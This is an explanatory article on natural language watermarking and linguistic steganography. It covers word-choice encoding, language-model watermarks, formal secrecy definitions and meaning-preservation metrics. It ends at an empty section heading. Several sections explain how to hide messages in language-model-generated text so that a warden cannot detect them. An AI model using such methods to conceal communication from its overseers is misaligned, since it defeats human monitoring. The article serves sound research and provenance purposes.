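# Natural language watermarking: marking a text while keeping its meaning

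## What it means to hide a mark in ordinary text

Natural language watermarking puts a detectable mark into the wording of a text that people still want to read. The mark is made of word choices that make little difference to a reader, such as "about" instead of "roughly", and someone who knows where to look can find it later. Early work aimed mainly to trace leaked copies and prove ownership. Much current work aims to recognise text generated by a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word.

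A publisher might sell a market report to a thousand subscribers and suspect that one of them passes it on. An editor finds ten places in the report where either of two wordings will do, such as "about" or "roughly" four per cent, or "firms" or "companies". Ten two-way choices make 2^10 = 1,024 different versions, enough for every subscriber to get their own. When a copy turns up on a website, the publisher reads off the ten choices and looks up the matching name. A subscriber who sees only one copy has no reason to notice the mark, since every sentence is ordinary.

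### The parts of a marking scheme

The report before the editor varied it is the cover text, or carrier. Each subscriber receives a marked text. The information in the mark, here a subscriber's number, is the payload. Its size is measured in bits, so ten two-way choices hold ten bits. Much of this vocabulary goes back to a 1996 workshop, and Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, set it out for marks in pictures, sound and text. They call a mark that differs from copy to copy a fingerprint and compare it to a hidden serial number.

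A mark that carries a payload is called a multi-bit mark. A zero-bit mark can only be detected as present or absent, which is enough for a publisher that wants to recognise its own reports but doesn't need to identify who leaked them.

The key is the secret that determines where and how the mark goes in, and nobody can read the mark without it. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised cipher designers to assume that the enemy knows their method, so that security depends entirely on the key. Petitcolas and colleagues think this applies especially to marks meant as evidence, because the method will be revealed in court.

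A publisher who has kept the cover text can compare it with the marked version. Blind detection, which means reading the mark without the cover text, is harder. Atallah, McDonough and colleagues (2001) already listed it as a requirement in *Natural Language Processing for Information Assurance and Security*, because they did not want owners to have to store an unmarked copy of every text for ever.

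In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape by letter while a warden reads all their mail. A passive warden only tries to tell whether a letter hides something, and changes nothing. An active attacker changes the text to destroy the mark while keeping the text useful. Wartime censors did this by hand. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells the story of a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased" and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The word "dead" had evidently been the message. Steganography, the craft of hiding messages, fails once a warden notices a hidden message, but a tracing mark still works after it is noticed, unless someone makes it unreadable.

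### Marks in the layout and marks in the wording

The publisher could also have left the words alone and varied the look of the page. *Copyright protection for the electronic distribution of text documents* (Brassil, Low and Maxemchuk, 1999) describes copies that differ in the position or shape of lines, words or characters, with a record of who received each one. Petitcolas and colleagues report a trial of this kind in which moving a line up or down by a three-hundredth of an inch encoded a one or a zero. Most people could not see the shift, and it survived repeated photocopying.

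On a screen, invisible characters and lookalike letters do the same job. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" look identical in most fonts, but a computer stores them as different characters. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, calculate that English text could carry about 7 bits per character in this way if one counts every available substitute. That is an enormous amount. Older schemes that edit the wording typically manage one or two bits per sentence, by the estimate in Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*

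Retyping a text removes layout marks, and so does scanning a page and converting the image back into characters. Nemecek and colleagues found that replacing lookalike letters and odd spaces with standard forms and deleting invisible characters erased the mark in all 40 language varieties they tested. Odd characters can also appear by accident. In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported unusual narrow spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

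A case at the carmaker Tesla involves both kinds of mark, if the accounts are right. In 2008 a blog published a letter from an insider who wrote that the company had only about $9 million in cash. Elon Musk later said on Twitter that Tesla had caught the leaker by sending everyone a seemingly identical email with one or two spaces between the sentences, in a different pattern for each person. The Intercept (2022) points out that nine sentences would allow up to 512 patterns, and that Tesla then had fewer than 400 employees. It adds that Musk's biographer gives a different account, involving printer logs, so the spacing may not have caught anyone.

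The website Gawker reported in 2009 that Musk had also tried varying the words, with "I am" in some copies of an email and "I'm" in others. Retyping the email would have erased the spacing marks but kept the wording. The scheme failed because Tesla's general counsel apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole staff, who could then compare it with theirs or leak his instead.

Some marks appear to be part of the wording but work like marks in the layout. The lyrics site Genius once alternated straight and curly apostrophes so that they spelled "red-handed" in Morse code, and the pattern then appeared in Google's search results. The Intercept counts this as a mark in the syntax, but anyone retyping the lyrics with a single kind of apostrophe would have removed it. "Natural language watermarking" usually refers to marks that would survive someone reading the text aloud to a typist.

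### How a number becomes a choice of words

*Natural Language Watermarking* (Topkara, Taskiran and Delp, 2005) gives a small but complete example of how to hide a mark in text. Each gap in the sentence "Midshire is a … little …" has a numbered list of words that could fill it.

| Number | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wonderful | city |
| 1 | decent | town |
| 2 | fine | |
| 3 | great | |
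| 4 | nice | |

Suppose the payload is the three bits 101, which is binary for 5. The sender has to express 5 with one digit that runs from 0 to 4 and another that is 0 or 1. Numbers of this sort, in which each digit has its own base, are called mixed-radix numbers (hours and minutes are a familiar case). If a₁ is the first digit and a₀ the second, the rule is

2 × a₁ + a₀ = 5.

Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 with remainder 1, so a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1. Word 2 in the first list is "fine" and word 1 in the second is "town", so the marked text is "Midshire is a fine little town."

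The reader reverses these steps. "Fine" is 2 and "town" is 1, so the number is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is 101 in three binary digits. Detection is blind, meaning the reader doesn't need to know whether the cover text had "wonderful" and "city" or some other pair. But the reader does need the same lists in the same order. The example has no key, so anybody who has the lists can read the mark. A key could set the order of the words in each list or select which sentences carry bits.

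There are 5 × 2 = 10 possible sentences, and three bits use eight of them, numbered 0 to 7. Numbers 8 and 9 would be "nice little city" and "nice little town", so the word "nice" never appears with three-bit payloads. Using one combined number can fit more bits into the same gaps than filling each gap separately. Two gaps with three possible words each hold two bits in total if filled separately, but their nine combinations are enough for three bits.

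Even a sentence this short shows the subject's main trade-off, between robustness, fidelity and capacity. If an editor changes "town" to "city", the reader decodes the payload as 4 instead of 5. Robustness is how well the mark can still be read after such edits. The sender can raise it by repeating the payload in later sentences, but the text then carries less. Fidelity is how far the marked text keeps the meaning, precision, style and function of the cover text. "Decent" is fainter praise than "wonderful", and if Midshire is legally a city, "town" is an error. A careful sender would remove the doubtful words from the lists, but shorter lists hold fewer bits. Capacity, the number of bits a text can carry, therefore means little until the required fidelity and robustness are set.

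### Why a text has so little slack

In a digital photograph, the brightness of each point is a number, commonly between 0 and 255. Changing the last binary digit of that number moves the brightness by one step, which is too small to see, and a picture of a thousand by a thousand points has at least a million such digits. Similarly, Anderson and Petitcolas could delete or duplicate one sample in every 500 of a classical recording without anyone in their laboratory hearing it. But deleting one word in 500 from a contract can change its meaning, particularly if the word is "not".

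Topkara and colleagues attribute the difference to how language works. A sentence's meaning depends on its separate units and how they fit together, so even a small local change can alter the meaning or break the grammar. No word is one step away from "town" in the way that brightness 131 is one step away from 130. A dictionary of synonyms doesn't solve the problem, because a word can have several senses with different synonyms. "Bank", for example, may mean a financial institution, the edge of a river or something to sit on. Even two names for the same person aren't always interchangeable, since a reader who believes that Spiderman saved us may deny that Peter Parker did.

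Ordinary text has little room for a long hidden message. Atallah and colleagues imagined a payload that would state in plain English who owned the text, who had licensed it and on what date. Their sample sentence takes about 60 characters, or nearly 500 bits in the usual encoding. At one or two bits per sentence, the cover text would need several hundred sentences. A serial number that points to an entry in a private register needs far fewer bits, and ten are enough to number a thousand subscribers.

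Slack also helps an attacker, who can make the same kinds of unnoticed changes as the owner. This is why marks in the last digits of a photograph's pixel values are trivial to wipe out.

### Tokens, entropy and p-values

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and draws one at random according to these probabilities. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. The probabilities provide a weighted list of acceptable words for that exact sentence, which is better than a fixed list of synonyms. A generation-time watermark, which is added while the model writes, can use the key and the last few words to determine the draw instead of an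 ordinary random number.

How much room this leaves depends on the entropy, which measures how open the choice of the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Two equally likely words give 1 bit of entropy, and five equally likely words, like the five for Midshire, give about 2.3. If one word has a probability of 99 per cent and another has the remaining 1 per cent, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word can only be "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words that could carry a mark. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which a model's output is completely determined and nobody can tell marked text from unmarked text.

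Detecting such a mark requires a statistical test. In one common design, the key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model favours the half labelled "green". About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a text with 65 green tokens out of 100. Its p-value, the probability that an unmarked text of the same length would have at least that many green tokens by chance, is between one and two in a thousand. That is suggestive for a single document, but someone who screens a million unmarked documents at that threshold will flag well over a thousand of them.

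### From word spacing to language models

Anderson and Petitcolas report that in the 1980s Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks of cabinet papers, apparently had ministers' word processors encode their identity in the word spacing. Published research on such layout marks dates from the early 1990s. In 1992 Peter Wayner described mimic functions, which generate a new text from the payload. Each rule of a small grammar has its own string of bits, and the payload selects the rules. In the illustration by Topkara and colleagues, 1011001 becomes "Everybody wants apples." Longer texts of this kind tend towards nonsense, so they can fool a computer but hardly a person, and nobody would want to read them for their own sake. A group at Purdue University instead worked on marking texts that people do want to read. It presented a scheme based on word choice in 2000 and one based on sentence structure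 in 2001. In 2005 Topkara and colleagues still knew of no fully working system beyond the proof-of-concept stage.

Machine-written text changed the problem because whoever runs the program controls every word as it is generated. A method from 2011, which Google presumably used in its translation service, marked machine translations so that they could be kept out of later training data. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed using a key to draw a language model's next token, and a group at the University of Maryland published the green-token design soon afterwards. Google then used SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and described it in a *Nature* paper in 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The mark is evidence that Claude was involved and contains no information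 about the user. The same techniques have since been applied to existing texts. Fernandez and colleagues have a language model rewrite a finished text and mark the new wording as it is generated. Any mark added to an existing text is a post-hoc watermark, including the publisher's ten hand-made choices.

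## Choosing between a watermark, a hidden message and a detachable record

Ten small choices of wording can identify a subscriber's copy of a market report. An insider at the publisher could use the same ten places and the same pairs of words to pass an accomplice ten bits a week, while a suspicious employer reads everything the company sends out. The publisher needs the report to stay accurate and the mark to stay in it, whereas the insider needs nobody to suspect that the report contains a message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separates steganography from watermarking by purpose in much the same way. Steganography hides the fact that two people are communicating, and watermarking asserts who owns a text or where it comes from.

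| Question | Watermark | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cover text have value of its own? | Yes, readers want it | Usually not, it is a disguise |
| Who is the adversary? | An active attacker who wants the text without the mark | A passive warden who wants to know whether there is a message |
| May others know that a mark exists? | Often yes | No |
| How large is the payload? | A bare "present", or a short number | The whole message |
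| How much editing must it survive? | As much as leaves the text useful | Often none |
| How much harm does a false detection do? | It can lead to a false accusation | Little, the receiver reads nonsense |

Most of the table follows from its first row. Because the report is worth money, a thief wants to remove the mark and keep the report readable, so the mark has to survive any editing that leaves the report usable. Yan and colleagues note that some work on steganography treats robustness as optional.

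A watermark can be public knowledge. Anthropic announced its own in advance, and a publisher who tells subscribers that every copy is different may even deter a leak. Secrecy would be hard to keep anyway. Topkara (2007) points out in *New Designs for Improving the Efficiency and Resilience of Natural Language Watermarking* that anyone who compares a cover text with its marked version will easily find the changed words, and two subscribers who compare copies are in nearly the same position. The insider sending a hidden message, however, must avoid even a rumour that the message exists.

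The publisher's ten bits only have to identify a name in a register. The insider and the accomplice could likewise send a number if they had agreed on a numbered list of messages beforehand. Otherwise, the payload has to be the message itself.

A false detection can do more harm with a watermark than with a hidden message. An accomplice who looks for a hidden message in a report that contains none will read gibberish and throw it away, but a publisher who wrongly detects a subscriber's number in an unmarked article may sue the wrong person. Some watermarks don't carry that risk. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) gives the example of a company that filters its own model's output out of new training data, where discarding a few human texts by mistake does little harm.

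### What a marked text has to keep

Topkara lists four properties that a marked text must keep, and adds that how much each one matters depends on the genre, the writer and the readers.

- **Meaning** comes first, because it makes up most of what the text is worth, and a change to it disturbs the communication between author and reader.
- **Grammaticality** keeps the text readable. It also has a defensive purpose, since a program that models ordinary language can search for anomalies, and a broken sentence shows it where the mark is.
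- **Fluency** keeps the meaning clear and easy to take in.
- **Style** matters in literature or a newspaper column. Here too there is a second reason, because an attacker whose software recognises authors can look for words that this author would not have chosen.

An author may care about some properties of a text and not others. In Topkara's example, a recipe writer wouldn't mind a change of style but would insist that the sentences stay in order.

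Topkara relaxes two of the four requirements when the goal is steganography. The text need not keep its meaning unless a human warden may read it, and fluency is not usually a concern. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems*, agree about meaning and consider it important when the carrier text itself matters, as in watermarking. They are strict about grammar and style even for hidden messages, because a lapse in either can show an adversary where the message is hidden.

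The exemption for fluency is the hardest to defend when people will read the text. In *Human- Versus Computer-Generated Text-Based Steganography*, Grosvald and Orgun (2012) tested Lunabel, a program that hides a message by replacing words from prepared lists. In an article on dinosaurs, it changed "65 million years ago" to "65 million things ago". On a scale from 1 to 7, 31 students rated the naturalness of Lunabel's texts at 4.58 on average, against 5.55 for ordinary texts. Grosvald and Orgun then posted similar texts in two internet discussion groups under invented names. Some members remarked on the odd English, and two guessed that a computer had altered or produced it, but nobody suspected a hidden message. A current language model is unlikely to write "things ago", but the experiment shows that ordinary readers can notice bad substitutions without being told to look for them.

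### Changing a text or writing a new one

Grosvald and Orgun also tested a method that starts without a cover text. A program called Neko turns the message into a list of words, and a person writes a new text that uses those words in that order. The words that had spoiled the dinosaur article, such as "universe", "things" and "characteristic", fitted easily into a passage on whether humanity is alone in the cosmos. Readers gave the Neko texts 5.42 for naturalness, not significantly different from the score for ordinary texts.

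Bihani and Rayz divide the field into carrier modification and carrier generation. Someone who modifies a text has to balance keeping its meaning against fitting in more bits. Someone who generates a text only has to make it resemble human writing, and can fit in more bits. Yan and colleagues explain that, with language models, this is because a sender who generates text can use the model's whole vocabulary at every step, while a sender who modifies text is limited to the few places where the existing wording can be changed.

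Suppose a depot clerk sends head office one sentence every evening. The lorry is late half the time, and the clerk uses the more common wording nine times out of ten.

| Sentence | Share of evenings |
|---|---|
| The lorry was late. | 45% |
| The lorry was delayed. | 5% |
| The lorry was on time. | 45% |
| The lorry was punctual. | 5% |

Suppose the clerk starts to hide messages and wants these shares to stay the same, so that nobody notices. If the sentence has to be true, the clerk can choose only the wording, not whether to report the lorry as late. A choice between two wordings with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the clerk can send at most 0.47 bits per evening on average. If the sentence need not be true, the clerk can also choose between late and on time. This adds one bit and raises the maximum to about 1.47 bits, roughly three times as much.

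The publisher cannot use this method. Subscribers pay for a particular forecast, and a fluent report with different figures would be worthless to them however many bits it held. A company that runs a chatbot has more freedom than an editor but less than a spy. It has no finished text to protect, so it can use every step at which the model has a real choice, but the result still has to answer the user's question.

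### A formal test of secrecy

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's task as a hypothesis test. Did this text come from an ordinary sender or from one who hides messages? Let P_C(x) be the probability that an ordinary sender produces the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide produces it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two distributions differ:

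D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. The warden can then do no better than guess, and the system is perfectly secure. If the divergence is below a small number ε, the system is ε-secure. A warden who never accuses an ordinary sender will then miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε), which is more than 99 per cent for ε = 0.01.

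The definition assumes that the warden knows a lot. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states that the sender, the receiver and the warden all know P_C, and that the warden may also know how the other two generate their key. The warden does not know the key itself or which cover text the sender would otherwise have sent. Cachin distinguishes this model from schemes in which the sender modifies a cover text that the warden already has.

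Another definition limits the warden's computing power. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (2008) credits Hopper, Langford and von Ahn with the first rigorous version. Here the two distributions may differ, as long as no test that runs in a feasible (technically, polynomial) amount of time can tell them apart. For every such test A,

|Pr[A says "hidden" when shown texts with messages] − Pr[A says "hidden" when shown ordinary texts]| < negl(λ).

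The security parameter λ sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ, such as 1/λ or 1/λ². Modern encryption offers the same kind of guarantee, in which a difference may exist but nobody can compute it in time to use it.

Neither definition refers to what a particular text was supposed to mean. The clerk who picks freely among the four sentences, in their usual shares, has a divergence of exactly zero and misinforms head office on half of all evenings. Now take a clerk who always tells the truth but hides a full bit in the wording, so that "delayed" becomes as common as "late" and "punctual" as common as "on time". Each sentence now has a share of 25 per cent, and

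D = 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits per evening.

Every message is accurate, but the texts fail the test. In twenty evenings this clerk will use one of the two rare wordings about ten times, while an ordinary clerk has about a seven in a million chance of using them ten times or more.

The untruthful clerk is safe only from a warden who sees just the sentences. If the warden also knows when the lorry arrived, we have to compare pairs of arrival time and sentence. An ordinary clerk's sentence always fits the arrival, while the untruthful clerk's fits only half the time, so the divergence between the two clerks' pairs is 1 bit per evening, up from 0 for the sentences alone. This explains Topkara's exception for human wardens, since meaning matters to a steganographer to the extent that the warden can check it.

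Anyone who needs both secrecy and fidelity therefore has to require each separately. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* requires the cover text and the version with the message to have identical distributions, and it separately limits the distortion between them. The truthful clerk can meet both requirements by keeping to the usual shares, but can then send only 0.47 bits per evening instead of 1.

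When a language model writes the text, P_C usually describes the model's own output, so zero divergence only means that the text looks like the model's other writing. A prisoner whose letters suddenly read like a chatbot's may still attract attention. Yan and colleagues warn that these guarantees alone do not make a text inconspicuous to people, and they found that most work in the field still lacks human evaluation.

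### Where the two fields overlap

The distinction is less clear than the table suggests, because a steganographer also wants low distortion. Small changes leave fewer traces for statistical tests to find, although Topkara notes that later detection methods showed that this does not guarantee secrecy. The insider worries about how much the report differs from ordinary reports, while the publisher worries about how much it differs from the original.

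Some work on steganography also assumes a warden who does more than read. Backes and Cachin analyse such adversaries in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*. Topkara describes a program, MarkErr, that hides bits in typing errors and chooses the errors to suit the opponent. Against a passive warden it may change "world" to "worod". Against an active attacker it gives priority to errors that are themselves words, such as "patty" for "party", presumably because a spelling checker would not correct them.

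Xiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*, leave the cover text unchanged and instead retrain a language model that guesses missing words. The receiver blanks out certain words, looks at the probabilities that the retrained model gives for each gap, and reads the message from where the actual word falls among them. The divergence is zero and fidelity is perfect, but the information is in the model, which the receiver has to obtain. This would not help the publisher, because all thousand subscribers would hold the same text. Even with a separately trained model for each subscriber, a leaked copy would yield a valid number with every model.

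Cryptographers also build watermarks from steganographic parts. In the design by Lin and colleagues, a language model writes a block of text. The system computes a digital signature for that block, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and hides it in the wording of the next block. A detector later extracts the signature and checks it against the previous block, which makes the mark hard to forge.

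Lin and colleagues name three differences between the hiding component and a complete watermark. The component carries a message, while their watermark only shows whether a text is marked. The component does not have to limit false positives. It also fills one block of fixed size at a time, while a watermark covers a response of any length. They regard the block size as a matter of convenience, and the yes-or-no answer comes from their definition, since multi-bit watermarks also carry messages. The remaining practical difference is that a complete watermark limits false positives, which matters a great deal to someone who will use the mark as evidence.

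They hide the signature while the model writes because nobody can guarantee that changes to a finished text are undetectable, even though the result may look much the same to a reader. An editor who marks a finished report can therefore try to keep it close to the original, but shouldn't promise that the mark can't be detected.

### Why one edit can ruin a hidden message

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing steganographic methods cannot serve as robust watermarks. The methods that best combine capacity with proven security require the receiver to have the same language model as the sender and to reproduce its probabilities exactly, word by word.

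Suppose that after "The train was" the model gives "late" a probability of 1/2, and "full" and "delayed" 1/4 each. The sender and receiver assign shorter codes to more likely words, so "late" stands for 0, "full" for 10 and "delayed" for 11. After "late", "again" and "today" are equally likely, so they stand for 0 and 1. To send 01, the sender writes "The train was late today".

An editor now changes "late" to "delayed". After "delayed" the model's probabilities are different, say 1/2 for "again" and 1/4 each for "today" and "twice", with the codes 0, 10 and 11. The receiver decodes "delayed today" as 1110, which is four bits instead of two, so every later bit moves two places. The codes for later words may also be wrong, because the model's predictions depend on the changed word. In the market report, the same kind of edit would damage only one of the ten bits.

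Exact decoding can fail even if nobody changes the text. Yan and colleagues describe how the receiver's software may split the same letters into different tokens, and how a model running on a company's servers may give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt.

Some newer methods let the receiver decode without the sender's model, but according to Guo and colleagues they often need tens of tokens per bit and are still sensitive to local edits. PURA gives up exact decoding. It treats each word as weak evidence about the payload and adds up the evidence over the whole text, so a changed word weakens the total but doesn't by itself prevent decoding. With 36 bits in 200 tokens, it recovered the entire payload from 91.7 per cent of texts, more than three times the rate of the best earlier method that also preserves the model's probabilities.

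Thirty-six bits are enough to give each of more than 68 billion recipients a different number. For a secret message, though, less than one bit for every five tokens would be a low rate. Yan and colleagues cite a recent steganographic method that uses almost all the entropy available from the model.

The criticism does not apply to all steganography. The hiding component in Lin and colleagues' design can tolerate a fixed proportion of changed bits, because an error-correcting code protects the payload and the receiver doesn't need the model's probabilities. But it tolerates only substitutions, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out a wide class of attacks on watermarks. Anyone choosing a method should ask how its decoder handles edits, whichever field the method comes from.

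### Records kept outside the wording

If the wording doesn't have to carry extra information, a separate record is simpler and leaves the text untouched. A digital signature shows that the holder of a key signed exactly this text, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. That would be a fault in a mark used for tracing, but it is what the parties to a contract want. Topkara suggests a fragile watermark, one designed to break when someone tampers with the text, for documents such as nuclear submarine manuals. If a signature can reliably stay with the file, it detects tampering without changing the text.

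A signature is separate from the text, so anyone who copies the words into a new document leaves it behind. Topkara adds that a thief can then sign the text as their own. To settle the dispute, the owner would need a time stamp that shows which version came first. Readers may also not know how to check a signature, or may not bother. Provenance metadata (a record of the author, date or software stored with a file), headers and footnotes are just as easy to remove.

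Duplicate search, by contrast, uses software to compare the words of a suspect text with the original and report matching passages. It needs no preparation beyond keeping the original. Topkara considers this sufficient for detecting plagiarism but points out that a match does not show who had the text first. A match would be even less useful for tracing a leak. If all thousand subscribers received the same report, a copy on a website could have come from any of them. The publisher can narrow down the source only if the copies differ, and a watermark consists of deliberate differences in their wording.

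The publisher can combine all three. It varies the ten word choices, signs each finished version so subscribers can check that it is genuine, and later searches the web for copies and reads the mark in any it finds. It must mark the text before signing it, because changing even one word would invalidate the signature.

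## Deciding what must stay the same and how much may change

Before marking a text, someone has to decide what must stay the same and how much of the rest may change. The publisher's editor marked the market report by varying ten wordings, including "firms" and "companies". In a paragraph on tax, those two words may not be interchangeable, because a partnership of lawyers is a firm but in many countries not a company.

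### What gives a text its value

What must stay the same depends on the genre. According to Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006), in *Words Are Not Enough*, a user manual must stay precise, but its style can be clumsy. Precision also matters more than style in a newswire report, while style matters more in an editorial. A text that only accompanies a video or a picture may need less of both. Topkara adds emails, blogs and forum posts to this last group, which people write quickly and nobody expects to be perfect. A recipe writer has good reason to insist on the order of the sentences, because egg whites must be whipped before they are folded in.

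Swapping a word for a near-synonym tends to make a text less precise, while rearranging a sentence tends to harm its style. By that reasoning, an editor should mark a manual by rearranging its sentences and leave the technical terms alone. Rearranging can still cause mistakes. "After closing the lid, press the switch" and "Press the switch after closing the lid" mean the same, but someone who follows the second version while reading it may press the switch first.

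For the market report, the protected list would include figures, names, dates, quotations, negations and every word that says how certain, how frequent or how exact something is. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, calls the claims in that last group "commitments" and checks them by looking for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. If an editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits only the first wording. The check doesn't require knowing the true value. Running it in reverse also catches edits that turn "exactly" into "roughly", which withdraw a claim the author meant to make. "About four per cent" and "roughly four per cent" pass in both directions, so the editor could use that pair.

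### Small changes with large effects

Topkara and colleagues wrote a program that turns passive sentences into active ones. The noun after "by" in a passive sentence usually names whoever performs the action, so the program makes it the subject. Given "presidential elections must be held by october", it produced "october had to hold presidential elections". Topkara and colleagues counted this as a successful transformation because they required only that the result be grammatical.

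Moving a phrase can also change the facts a text states. In a news story about the chess player Bobby Fischer, Topkara moves the description "ex-chess champion" from the first sentence to the second, where it replaces "his". The second sentence then describes an "Ex-chess champion's historic win over Russian Boris Spassky" in 1972, but Fischer first became world champion by winning that match. Swapping two names for the same person can cause a similar problem, since a newspaper that printed "Peter Parker" in place of "Spiderman", or the reverse, would reveal his secret identity.

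Whether a substitution is safe can depend on a distant part of the text. Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006) point out in *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity* that Daniel Defoe would not accept "sixth day of the week" for "Friday" in *Robinson Crusoe*, because Friday is a character. They would allow "carnivore" for "lion" in some texts, but not in one where a wolf also features prominently, because the reader could no longer tell which animal was meant. "Big cat" would still be acceptable there.

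It would be convenient to have a distance between words, so that an editor could add up small steps and know how far the text had moved. Distances on a map obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route from a to c is never longer than the route through b:

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Words break this rule. A road can "go" south or "lead" south, and a sofa can "go" with the chairs or "blend" with them. So "go" is close to both "lead" and "blend", but "lead" and "blend" are far apart. Changing "this door leads to the basement" to "this door goes to the basement" does little harm. If someone else then replaces "goes" with its synonym "blends", the sentence becomes nonsense. Two changes that are each within a limit can therefore add up to damage far beyond both limits.

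Topkara and colleagues keep a different property of ordinary distance, symmetry, which means that a change counts as equally large in both directions. This is also questionable, because replacing "lion" with "big cat" leaves a true sentence true, but replacing "big cat" with "lion" adds a claim that may be false.

### What automatic scores measure

Proofreading a thousand versions of a report is impractical, so most research relies on automatic scores. An old one is BLEU, developed for machine translation. It calculates the shares of single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs in a new text that also occur in the reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A score of 1 means the texts are identical.

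The program in *Words Are Not Enough* turned "doctors said he was alive but in critical condition" into "he was alive but in critical condition doctors said". If the full stop counts as a word, all 10 words match, as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 4 of 7 runs of four. The score is

(10/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.726.

The sentence means the same as before but has lost more than a quarter of the possible score. Replacing the first word instead gives "nobody said he was alive but in critical condition". The shares are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7, and the score is 0.88. BLEU thus scores a denial of the report higher than a harmless reordering. Topkara and colleagues knew that the score was unsuited to single sentences and used it mainly to see how many sentences their software could handle. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) recounts that Sulem and colleagues found little or no correlation between BLEU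 and human ratings of meaning when a rewrite splits sentences.

Newer scores compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers. SBERT computes one embedding for a whole sentence or passage, and the score measures how close two embeddings are in direction. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. Unlike BLEU, both can give credit for a synonym.

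They do much worse with a small change that reverses the meaning. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, took sentences from two Quebec statutes and made 373 minimal edits, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). On average an edited sentence shared 93 per cent of its words with the original. To see how strongly a score m reacts, Baral compares the original sentence s with itself, with the edited version s′ and with an unrelated sentence u, and calculates

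(m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u)).

The result is the drop in score caused by the edit, as a share of the score's working range. A share of 1 would mean that the reversed sentence scores as low as an unrelated one, and a share near 0 means that the edit hardly changes the score. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 297 insurance clauses, which a language model had simplified and five law students had rated for legal meaning.

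| Score | Original with itself | With reversed sentence | With unrelated sentence | Share of range | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 0.29 |
| Sentence embedding (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 0.41 |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.30 |
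| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 0.76 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 0.40 |

Baral tested seven embedding scores on an edit that reversed the meaning of the law, and each score changed by at most 4 per cent of its range. A similarity of 0.98 therefore does not mean that 98 per cent of the meaning is intact.

The entailment test reacted most. It uses a model trained to estimate whether one sentence follows from another, and runs it in both directions. If the new sentence does not follow from the original, the rewrite has added something. If the original does not follow from the new sentence, the rewrite has lost something. But the model is erratic. It gave sentences compared with themselves an average score of only 0.78, and a common rule that identical texts must get the top score would have excluded it. Baral also notes that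 negations and words like "must" resemble the examples used to train such models, which may have made the result look better than it is. The experiment also had no group of harmless paraphrases, so it does not show how often an entailment test would reject good edits. That rate matters for watermarking because each good edit the test rejects leaves one fewer place to encode the payload.

Perplexity measures fluency. A language model reads the text and gives a probability P to each word in view of the words before it, and for N words

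perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ P).

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. "October had to hold presidential elections" should score badly. "Presidential elections must be held by November" should score well even though it gives the wrong month, because ordinary perplexity doesn't compare the rewrite with the original. Fernandez and colleagues reduce this weakness by putting the original in front of the rewrite when they compute a closely related score. But predictable wording still scores better, and readers may have bought a novel for its unpredictable wording.

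### Human readers and model judges

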